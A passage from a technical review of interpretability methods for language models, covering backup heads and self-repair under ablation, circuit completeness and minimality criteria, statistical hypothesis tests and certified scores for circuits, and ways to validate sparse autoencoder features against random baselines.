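Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where contributions usually add up, so each one is detectable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, later reported something close to it in GPT-2 small. They sorted connections into AND groups, where the model needs every connection, OR groups, where one is enough, and ADDER groups, where the effects add up. Removing one connection from an OR group barely changed the output.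 This result follows partly from their method, which labelled a connection OR only if a noising search had left it out. But the connections in an OR group came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which the labelling did not guarantee.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues traced which heads were now producing the answer. They classed eight heads as backups because these belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, which is a somewhat arbitrary boundary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model. One of the negative name movers also reversed its effect after the ablation and began to push the output towards the right name.

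Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation again. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so the backups do provide part of the compensation. But they were already contributing before the ablation, so "backup" exaggerates how dormant they are.

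McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. They then compared each layer's *direct effect* with the *total effect* of ablating it. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the ablation, including through the resulting changes in later layers.

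Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 1 logit would therefore appear to contribute 0.3, and a test with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject it. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

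Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common but incomplete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the effect of the removed head. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size magnifies what remains, and the model appears to compensate even though no other head has responded.

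Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery still mostly works despite this problem. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large percentage reduction in their measured effect leaves them above the cut-off. Borderline components are most at risk of being missed, especially if the model repairs some of them more than others.

### Repair in larger models

The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran IOI on six Pythia models and ablated heads that retrieve the right name. They compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. Other components compensated for the entire loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but left about 0.38 logits of it in the model with 12 billion. A necessity test with a cut-off of 0.25 logits would therefore reject these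 heads in the smaller model and accept them in the larger one, although they contributed the same amount in both.

Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the answer, and that do so less when the signal they respond to weakens. These heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less suppression to lose. Backups still mattered in the largest model. In a second experiment, where the ablated heads had contributed 0.85 logits, holding the backups at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

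Larger models are not always easier to test, however. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five clearest induction heads in each of several models. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their ability to exploit repeated sequences, and GPT-2 large lost the least. Its small loss may be due less to compensation than to the number of heads that share the work, since the same analysis put 184 of its 720 heads in the group that contains the induction heads.

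Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that "repair" is the right description. They argue that the components that seem to switch on after an ablation were already opposing the removed signal, and that the ablation releases this *counterweight*. To test this, they gradually reduced and then reversed a signal in four models with seven to nine billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. A backup that activates only after a failure should show no response at first and then a rise. Instead, the responses of 68 of the 81 directions they tested fitted a straight line, and 52 of those 68 directions were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the responses of seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted a straight line, and all seven heads were counterweights. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because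 the researchers selected directions that write words for truth or falsity.

If they are right, whether some apparent false negatives are really errors depends on what the explanation claims. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and another component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3, its true net effect. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the model doesn't use the head, but not that the head makes little difference to the output. The other component also belongs in a full account of the undamaged model, since it is active there too.

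### Completeness, minimality and the choice of K

Wang and colleagues designed two criteria to account for redundancy. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, K a set of parts from the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without those parts. F is the average logit difference.

- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for *every* K. The circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for each part v, |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for *some* K that doesn't contain v. Each part matters under at least one kind of damage.

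In the example with two paths, a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is A, removing it lowers the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the model's at 4. A circuit with both paths passes. Removing A alone doesn't change its output, but if K is B, removing A as well lowers the output from 4 to 0. Because K can be chosen freely, the test keeps redundant parts that an ordinary necessity test would reject.

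Testing completeness on every subset of the circuit's 26 heads is impractical, because there are about 67 million. Wang and colleagues instead tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built up one head at a time to maximize the mismatch between the circuit and the model. The IOI circuit did well on the first two. The third produced a mismatch of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the criterion as written. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46, but even the random sets and whole classes showed that it was incomplete.

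Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though the details for three of them are less convincing.

| Head | Role | Logit difference after removing K | After removing the head too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.10** | Backup name mover | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| **9.0** | Backup name mover | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| **9.6** | Name mover | 1.91 | 2.11 |

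Saving head 10.10 from rejection is reasonable. Head 9.0 passed with a change of only 0.04, in a circuit that had already lost most of its ability to do the task. Head 9.6 passed because the formula ignores the sign of the change. Removing it raised the logit difference, whereas removing a name mover would be expected to lower it.

Searching over K also gives irrelevant parts many chances to pass. In a circuit of 26 heads, there are about 34 million possible choices of K for each head. If an irrelevant head had an independent 1% chance of passing with each choice, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts overlap, so the figure would be lower. Experimenters can limit the problem by choosing K based on the part's supposed role before seeing any results, or by running the same search on heads outside the circuit to see how often those pass.

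Gong and colleagues fix K in advance. They remove the three name movers, then rank every other head by how much its ablation effect has grown. This ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that no score based on a part's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In the second version of the two-path network, for example, B sends 0 on every normal input, just as a dead unit would.

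Adding their top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its mismatch with the model, for this one K, from 0.47 to 0.24. A rival method, which chose heads that had large effects after the name movers were removed, reduced it to 0.18. But removing the rival method's heads along with the name movers was much less like removing the documented backups. The wrong heads can therefore get a better completeness score when only a single K is tested.

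### For and against the smallest circuit

Backup parts can pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four other standards, listed below from weakest to strictest, and illustrates them with a network that XORs the outputs of six parts. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

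| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Quasi-minimal** | Some part is indispensable | Parts 1–5 |
| **Locally minimal** | Every single part is indispensable | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| **Subset-minimal** | No group of parts is dispensable | Parts 2 and 4 |
| **Cardinally minimal** | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

Testing one part at a time can leave excess parts in a circuit. In the circuit made up of parts 1, 2 and 3, removing part 2 or part 3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves part 1, which works by itself.

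One reason for strict tests is that the whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself. Without some minimality requirement, a researcher could submit all 144 heads as the explanation. Allowing extra parts also makes it easier for a circuit to score well by chance. Suppose ten heads play no role in a task but slightly disturb the output when ablated. Including or excluding each of them gives 1,024 versions of the same circuit, and the version that scores best on the test sentences will probably do so partly by luck.

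One objection to strict standards is that they penalise redundancy itself. The circuit containing both A and B fails all four standards because either path can be removed. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every connection in an AND or ADDER group but only one from each OR group. With ten OR groups of two connections each, there would be 1,024 equally small circuits, each omitting ten real connections. The one a program returns can depend on its search order or random starting values. When Chen and colleagues combined noising with denoising, which detects OR groups, repeated runs agreed more closely and the circuits were about as faithful as before.

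Strict minimality therefore suits the claim that certain parts are *enough* for a task, but not the claim that they are *all* the parts the model uses. A researcher can defend both claims by listing a small core and its backups separately and stating which failure makes each backup matter.

### Disabling a circuit with a missing backup

A missing backup path matters most when somebody tries to remove a behaviour. If a developer tried to stop GPT-2 small from identifying indirect objects by disabling only the three name movers, 95% of the logit difference would remain. Having wrongly rejected the backups, the developer would conclude that the model could no longer do the task. Testing the edited model would expose the mistake here, but it might not if the backup acted only on untested inputs. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in circuits from automated searches. Removing circuits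 found by noising alone disrupted the task less than removing equally large circuits found by both methods. Mueller asks whether missed causes also help explain why the components that matter most in ablation tests are often not the best places to edit a model, but he does not test this.

Disabling too many parts can also disrupt a model's behavior on unrelated text. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the documented backups, the KL divergence from the original model on such text was 0.09. When they removed eight heads chosen by a gradient method instead of the backups, the divergence was 0.47, and the IOI results were further from those of the documented removal.

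One precaution is to search again after removing the circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, and found no compact replacement with meaningful faithfulness. So redundancy is not inevitable, or at least not always easy to find. Both searches used the same gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and the second could have missed a backup that is spread across many connections or appears only on other kinds of input.

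## Hypothesis tests for circuits and which error they limit

Faithfulness and necessity scores have no agreed pass mark, so nobody can say how often they lead researchers to accept a wrong circuit or reject a right one. A statistical hypothesis test puts a known limit on the rate of only one of these errors. Which one depends on the null hypothesis, the claim the researcher assumes at the start.

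### Null hypothesis, significance level and power

A hypothesis test starts from an assumption called the *null hypothesis*. The researcher works out how the results would vary if the null were true, and rejects it if the actual result would then be very unusual. Rejecting a true null is a *Type I error*, and failing to reject a false one is a *Type II error*. The *significance level*, α, is the highest probability of a Type I error that the researcher will accept, usually 5%. The *p-value* is the smallest α at which the data would lead to rejection. *Power* is the probability of rejecting a false null, or one minus the probability of a Type II error. The researcher chooses α directly, but power depends on α, the amount of data, and how far the truth is from the null. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether a language model has become less accurate, requires a useful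 test to control Type I errors and then tries to make Type II errors as rare as possible.

A Type I error in a circuit test can be either a false positive or a false negative, depending on the null hypothesis. If the null is that the circuit performs as well as the full model, rejecting the null means rejecting the circuit. An α of 5% then means that at most 5% of good circuits fail, but it doesn't limit how many bad circuits pass. If the null is instead that the circuit is no more faithful than a random one, rejecting the null means accepting the circuit. In that case at most 5% of worthless circuits pass, but any number of good ones may fail.

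### Five tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed tests of both kinds, all with an α of 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Error that α limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | The circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often | Rejecting a good circuit |
| **Independence** | With the circuit removed, the model's remaining scores are unrelated to its original ones | Rejecting a good circuit |
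| **Minimality** | Each edge matters more than 90% of irrelevant edges do | Rejecting a good circuit |
| **Sufficiency** | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Accepting a poor circuit |
| **Partial necessity** | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Accepting a poor circuit |

They applied these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two came from Tracr models, so their true mechanisms are known. The others were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the Docstring circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model. The induction task is to continue a repeated sequence, such as by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

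| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both Tracr circuits** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Induction** | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Docstring** | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |
| **IOI** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Greater-Than** | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is easy to mix up which result counts as a pass in these tests. The paper's own summary table marks passes with ticks, but its caption defines a tick as a rejected null, which would be a failure in these three tests.

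The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model on the same prompt. With a tolerance of 0.1, the null hypothesis is that the true share is between 40% and 60%. The circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts for IOI, 10% for Docstring, 7% for Greater-Than and 3% for induction. The size of the difference doesn't matter. An IOI circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one that alternated between 0 and 7 where the model gives 3.5 would pass. The Tracr circuits match their models exactly and so never outscore them, so applying the formula literally would reject two perfect circuits. Shi and colleagues sensibly excluded them from the calculation and counted them as passing.

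The **independence** test checks whether the full model's scores across prompts are related to its scores with the circuit removed. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism, they should be unrelated. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with a statistic that also detects non-linear patterns, then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times to see how often chance alone produces a stronger relationship. The p-value was 0.67 for induction, 0.01 for IOI and Docstring, and below 0.001 for Greater-Than. But a circuit that contains the whole mechanism could still fail the test. For example, if the model slightly favours common names in any sentence, that preference would affect its scores both with and without the IOI circuit.

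**Minimality.** To decide whether an edge matters, one needs to know how much an irrelevant edge would appear to matter. Shi and colleagues estimate this with *inflated* circuits:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average change in the score.
2. Add a random path to the original circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change again.
3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 random edges, or 10,000 for the circuits in GPT-2 small.
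4. Call the original edge unnecessary if the data show that its effect does not exceed 90% of those from step 3.

The method assumes that the random paths are irrelevant. If some of them carry useful information, real edges may look unnecessary by comparison. If the random edges have almost no effect, even a trivial edge will look necessary. Shi and colleagues use this to explain why they could remove some edges from the Docstring circuit without harm even though it had passed the test. However, they report in their appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the random ones, which contradicts the claim that it passed.

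The failures of the other two circuits are clearer. When the researchers removed edges starting with the least important, they could delete about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Some of the deleted edges may still be real backups, since the test also removes one edge at a time.

In a circuit with 100 edges, the minimality test has 100 chances to reject an edge wrongly. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of edges, in this case lowering it from 5% to 0.05% for each edge. The correction makes a circuit more likely to pass, because rejecting an edge requires stronger evidence, although researchers usually regard the correction as conservative. Larger circuits benefit most. The effect is small when the test uses many random edges for comparison. With 1,000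 of them, the uncorrected test rejects an edge if its effect exceeds those of fewer than about 88% of the random edges, and the corrected test lowers this threshold to about 87%.

**Sufficiency.** The researchers built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a chosen size. A candidate must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. This test rejects most poor circuits but also some good ones. A circuit that is more faithful than 95% of all random circuits built this way would fail 56% of the time.

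The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the Docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. A random circuit that contains the whole candidate circuit should do about as well as the candidate. If the candidate is the mechanism, random circuits should therefore match it only about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the Docstring circuit did.

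The IOI circuit passes one test easily and fails three others. These results are compatible because a circuit can be much better than a random one and still much worse than the full model.

**Partial necessity.** Removing any of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Docstring circuit no longer passed the test. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. The significance level accounts for chance in sampling the random circuits, but not for distortions caused by the ablation.

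### Passing for lack of data

In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the researcher fails to reject the null. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the Type II error of either test, so we don't know how often a bad circuit would pass.

The formula in their appendix is enough to work it out for equivalence. Suppose the model beats a circuit on 75% of prompts, close to the measured figure for IOI, and the tolerance is again 0.1.

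- **With 20 prompts**, the test rejects the circuit only if it wins on three or fewer, or on 17 or more. A circuit that wins a quarter of the time on average will win three or fewer about 23% of the time, so it passes in the other 77% of cases.
- **With 200 prompts**, the test rejects the circuit if it wins on 68 or fewer, or on 132 or more. The circuit will win about 50, so the test almost always rejects it.

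The significance level is 5% in both cases. A researcher who wanted a bad circuit to pass could simply test it on fewer prompts.

The independence test has the opposite problem when there is plenty of data. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are *exactly* unrelated, so with enough prompts it will reject a circuit over a trace of leftover information. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would still be statistically significant. The induction circuit's pass is hard to interpret because its data came from only 40 sequences of text, and a larger sample might have revealed a relationship.

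### Putting the burden on the claimant

Drug regulators solved a similar problem decades ago. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original. If the null hypothesis were that the two drugs are the same, a company could get approval by running a study too small to detect a difference. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore starts from the null hypothesis that the drugs differ by an unacceptable amount, and the company has to provide enough evidence to reject it (*Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, 2022 draft, finalized in May 2026).

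The usual procedure is called *two one-sided tests*. In a typical study, according to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both drugs at different times. One test must reject the claim that the generic's average blood level is 80% of the original's or lower, and the other must reject the claim that it is 125% or higher. This is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A Type I error now means accepting a drug that is not equivalent, which would benefit the company, and the probability of this error is at most 5%. A study that is too small produces a wide interval and fails, so the FDA recommends enough subjects for a power of at least 80%.

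We can apply the same idea to circuits by using the null hypothesis that the circuit wins on at most 40% or at least 60% of prompts. The table gives the probability that a circuit passes under each null.

| | Null: circuit matches the model | Null: circuit differs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Evenly matched circuit, 20 prompts** | 99.7% | 0% |
| **Circuit beaten on 75% of prompts, 20 prompts** | 77% | 0% |
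| **Evenly matched circuit, 200 prompts** | Almost 100% | 77% |
| **Circuit beaten on 75% of prompts, 200 prompts** | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

With 20 prompts, no circuit can pass the reversed test, because it would need at most seven wins to rule out a share of 60% and at least 13 to rule out a share of 40%. With 200 prompts, the test still rejects about a quarter of evenly matched circuits, but researchers can lower this fraction by collecting more data. Those who want a circuit accepted have a reason to do so, because a small sample now makes it less likely to pass.

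A failure under the reversed null isn't evidence that the circuit is bad. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which proposes the method for auditing algorithmic prices, adds a third verdict of "insufficient information" for when the confidence interval is too wide to fall entirely inside or outside the tolerance. It also argues that the burden should fall on whoever controls the system under test. This argument also applies fairly well to a developer who presents a circuit as evidence about its own model.

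Comparing a compressed language model with the original resembles comparing a circuit with its full model, since the smaller version is supposed to behave like the larger one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses two one-sided tests to check this equivalence. Under its preregistered plan, failing to find a difference did not count as proof of equivalence.

Choosing the margin is hard for circuits. The limits of 80% and 125% reflect a clinical judgement about which drugs should not reach the market, and there is no comparable judgement about circuits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin at which both tests would succeed. Readers can then compare that margin with the smallest difference they consider important.

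### Circuits that change with the data

Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as given. But most circuits come from a search on a sample of prompts, and another sample might have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how different. They used *bootstrap resampling*, which builds new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They made 100 datasets for each combination of model and task and ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on every one. They then compared the circuits in pairs using the *Jaccard index*:

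J = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

The average index over eight combinations of model and task was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index have about 72 edges in common. On IOI, the index was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but only 0.39 for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement met this standard, with every search returning the same circuit.

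Some of this variation comes from the model. When the researchers patched each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half of its average effect. The faster gradient-based estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. A search program uses these averages to decide whether to keep each edge, so a small shift in an average can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

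The search settings also affect which circuit is found. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three. Yet they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 20% and 19%. This could be another case in which several explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR networks that some of the same researchers studied earlier. Méloux and colleagues distinguish that possibility from instability due to noise. More data would reduce the noise but would not help to choose between circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

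A stability requirement can also produce both errors. It would reject a correct circuit that the search found only some of the time, and it can accept a bad circuit that the search keeps finding. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, the average index was comparatively high at 0.66, but the circuits disagreed with the model on 80% of prompts. With entirely new datasets of the same kind, the index rose to 0.80, and the circuits still disagreed on 77% of prompts.

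A test can also account for the search by including it in the null. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its whole selection procedure under a null in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable, and tests whether the real result is still unusual. This addresses the objection that a search will always find something that scores well. But the paper notes that rejecting this null doesn't establish that the selected parts are minimal or unique.

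### Certified scores

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, attaches error limits directly to scores such as IIA. The researcher first declares the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated. It is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the researcher also fixes the number of runs, n, in advance, then

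n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough to estimate the average to within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ. An estimate within ±0.02 at 95% confidence takes ln(40) / 0.0008, or about 4,600 runs.

This guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, since each check is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which give a new interval after every run. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can check after any run and stop at any time. The simplest version divides δ among all possible stopping points, so an estimate within ±0.02 would take about 31,000 runs instead of 4,600.

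In a more efficient version, each possible value of the average has an imaginary gambler who bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher can discard any value whose gambler does. When the scores vary little from run to run, the researcher can discard wrong values quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this method usually needed a tenth to a thirtieth as many runs as the simple version.

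One experiment certified circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. It copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a clean run into a corrupted one and measured the share of the lost logit difference that this recovered.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify at least 90% | Runs to certify at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
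| **7** | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| **13** | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

The simple method took 1,875 runs to certify that the 13 heads recover at least 90%, and 2,000 runs were not enough for 95%.

As with generic drugs, the claimant bears the burden of proof. The probability of certifying a circuit whose true recovery is below the threshold is at most 5%, while a good circuit may fail if the budget runs out. When researchers scan many candidates, Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of candidates. This is the Bonferroni correction again, but here it makes passing harder because it limits wrongful certification. It moderately increases the number of runs needed. Estimating 100 candidates to within ±0.02, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, takes about 10,400 runs for each instead of 4,600.

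A certificate applies only to the declared distributions. Asiaee also tested a network that recognises handwritten digits, after cutting one of its layers from 512 units to 256. The smaller network agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, agreement dropped to 69%, which somebody who saw only the certificate would not know.

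The score can also hide errors, because the IOI experiment counts any recovery above 100% as 100% and any below zero as zero. A patch that made the model favour the right name three times as strongly as usual would therefore get a perfect score.

Even with the right distribution and an accurate score, a test may estimate something other than what the researcher wants to know. The certificate for three heads, for example, concerns the name movers. Restoring their clean outputs supplies information that earlier heads computed, so the high recovery doesn't mean that the three heads perform the task on their own. It also doesn't mean that the model needs them, since the backup heads can take over.

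Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity reliably and identifying the causal structure of interest, and claims to address only estimation. The toy network from the dispute over subspace patching is an extreme case, because patching its illusory direction gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs. In the experiments with digits, a perfect score over 125 runs was enough to certify at least 95%, and the illusory direction would be certified at the same level after the same number of runs. Further runs would only narrow the interval around 100%.

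## Validating features against random baselines and causal tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of candidate features at once, while a circuit search usually ends with one circuit to test. Each feature is a separate explanation that could be wrong, and some will look meaningful by chance. Even networks with random weights yield features that do well on common tests.

### How a feature gets its label

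An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction, d, and adds the results:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately with few non-zero numbers. It doesn't involve concepts at all, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common automated procedure:

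1. Collect up to 15 passages of text on which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a short description of what they share, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Take 50 other passages that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Have another copy of the model predict, from the description alone, which of these passages activate the feature.

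The score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 50%. Random passages make the test fairly easy. A feature that responds only to banks could be labeled "money" and still score well, because few random passages mention money. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a label as well supported only after tests on near misses, which resemble the concept but shouldn't activate the feature.

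Researchers also use *probing*, *steering* and ablation. In the strictest form of probing, they find the one feature that best separates two classes, for example positive and negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on it. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards the concept. Labels and probes support readability claims, steering supports effect claims, and ablation comes closest to testing a use claim.

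Steering and ablation need some care because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. If the experimenter replaces an activation x with an edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone may change its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to keep x and add only the change in the chosen feature.

### Testing thousands of features

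The smaller SAEs in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) have 6,144 features. If a researcher tests each one for a correlation with sentiment at the 5% level, about 307 (6,144 × 0.05) will pass even if none has anything to do with sentiment. If the researcher then reads the top passages for the strongest few, they will probably find a plausible explanation for some.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level for each feature to 0.05 / 6,144, or about 0.0008%. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5% but misses many real features. A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected.

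To compare the rules, suppose that 100 of the 6,144 features are relevant and that each of those 100 has a true effect four times its standard error.

| Rule | Relevant features found | Irrelevant features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **5% level for each feature** | 98 | 302 |
| **FDR of 10%** | 79 | 8 |
| **Bonferroni at 5%** | 32 | 0.05 on average |

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) removes nearly all of the false features but also rejects about a fifth of the real ones, while the Bonferroni correction rejects two thirds of the real ones. The FDR is also closer to what the user of an explanation wants to know, because it is the expected share of accepted explanations that are false.

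Bonferroni correction still makes sense where a single false discovery would be a serious problem. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) applies it to features of video models, dividing the significance threshold by the size of the whole SAE dictionary. Most of those features never respond to the test videos, which show a moving ball, so they can't pass. Counting them makes the test stricter than necessary.

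### Knockoff features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the FDR with *model-X knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial decoy for a real feature. It has the same correlations with the other features, but the researcher generates it without using the sentiment labels, so it adds no information about sentiment. The method works as follows:

1. Generate one knockoff for each feature.
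2. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all the features and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of the feature's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Accept every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

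Here q is the target FDR. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by at least t is an estimate of how many irrelevant ones win by at least t.

Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active, and ran the method on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With q at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. For the inequality to hold, at most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

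Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But the method limits only false discoveries, not missed ones, so a feature that fails to pass isn't necessarily noise. A feature that duplicates another may get almost no weight because the classifier considers them together. The paper also describes the features with the most negative W as misleading, but irrelevant features should produce negative values by chance, and the method relies on this.

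The 10% guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false. It also requires an accurate model of how the features vary together. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model (a bell curve in many dimensions), which is a doubtful fit for SAE features because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. Even a correct selection supports only a readability claim, since the labels describe the reviews, not what the model does with them.

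### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

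*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it can't remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

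The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or the researcher didn't correct for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the small XOR networks.
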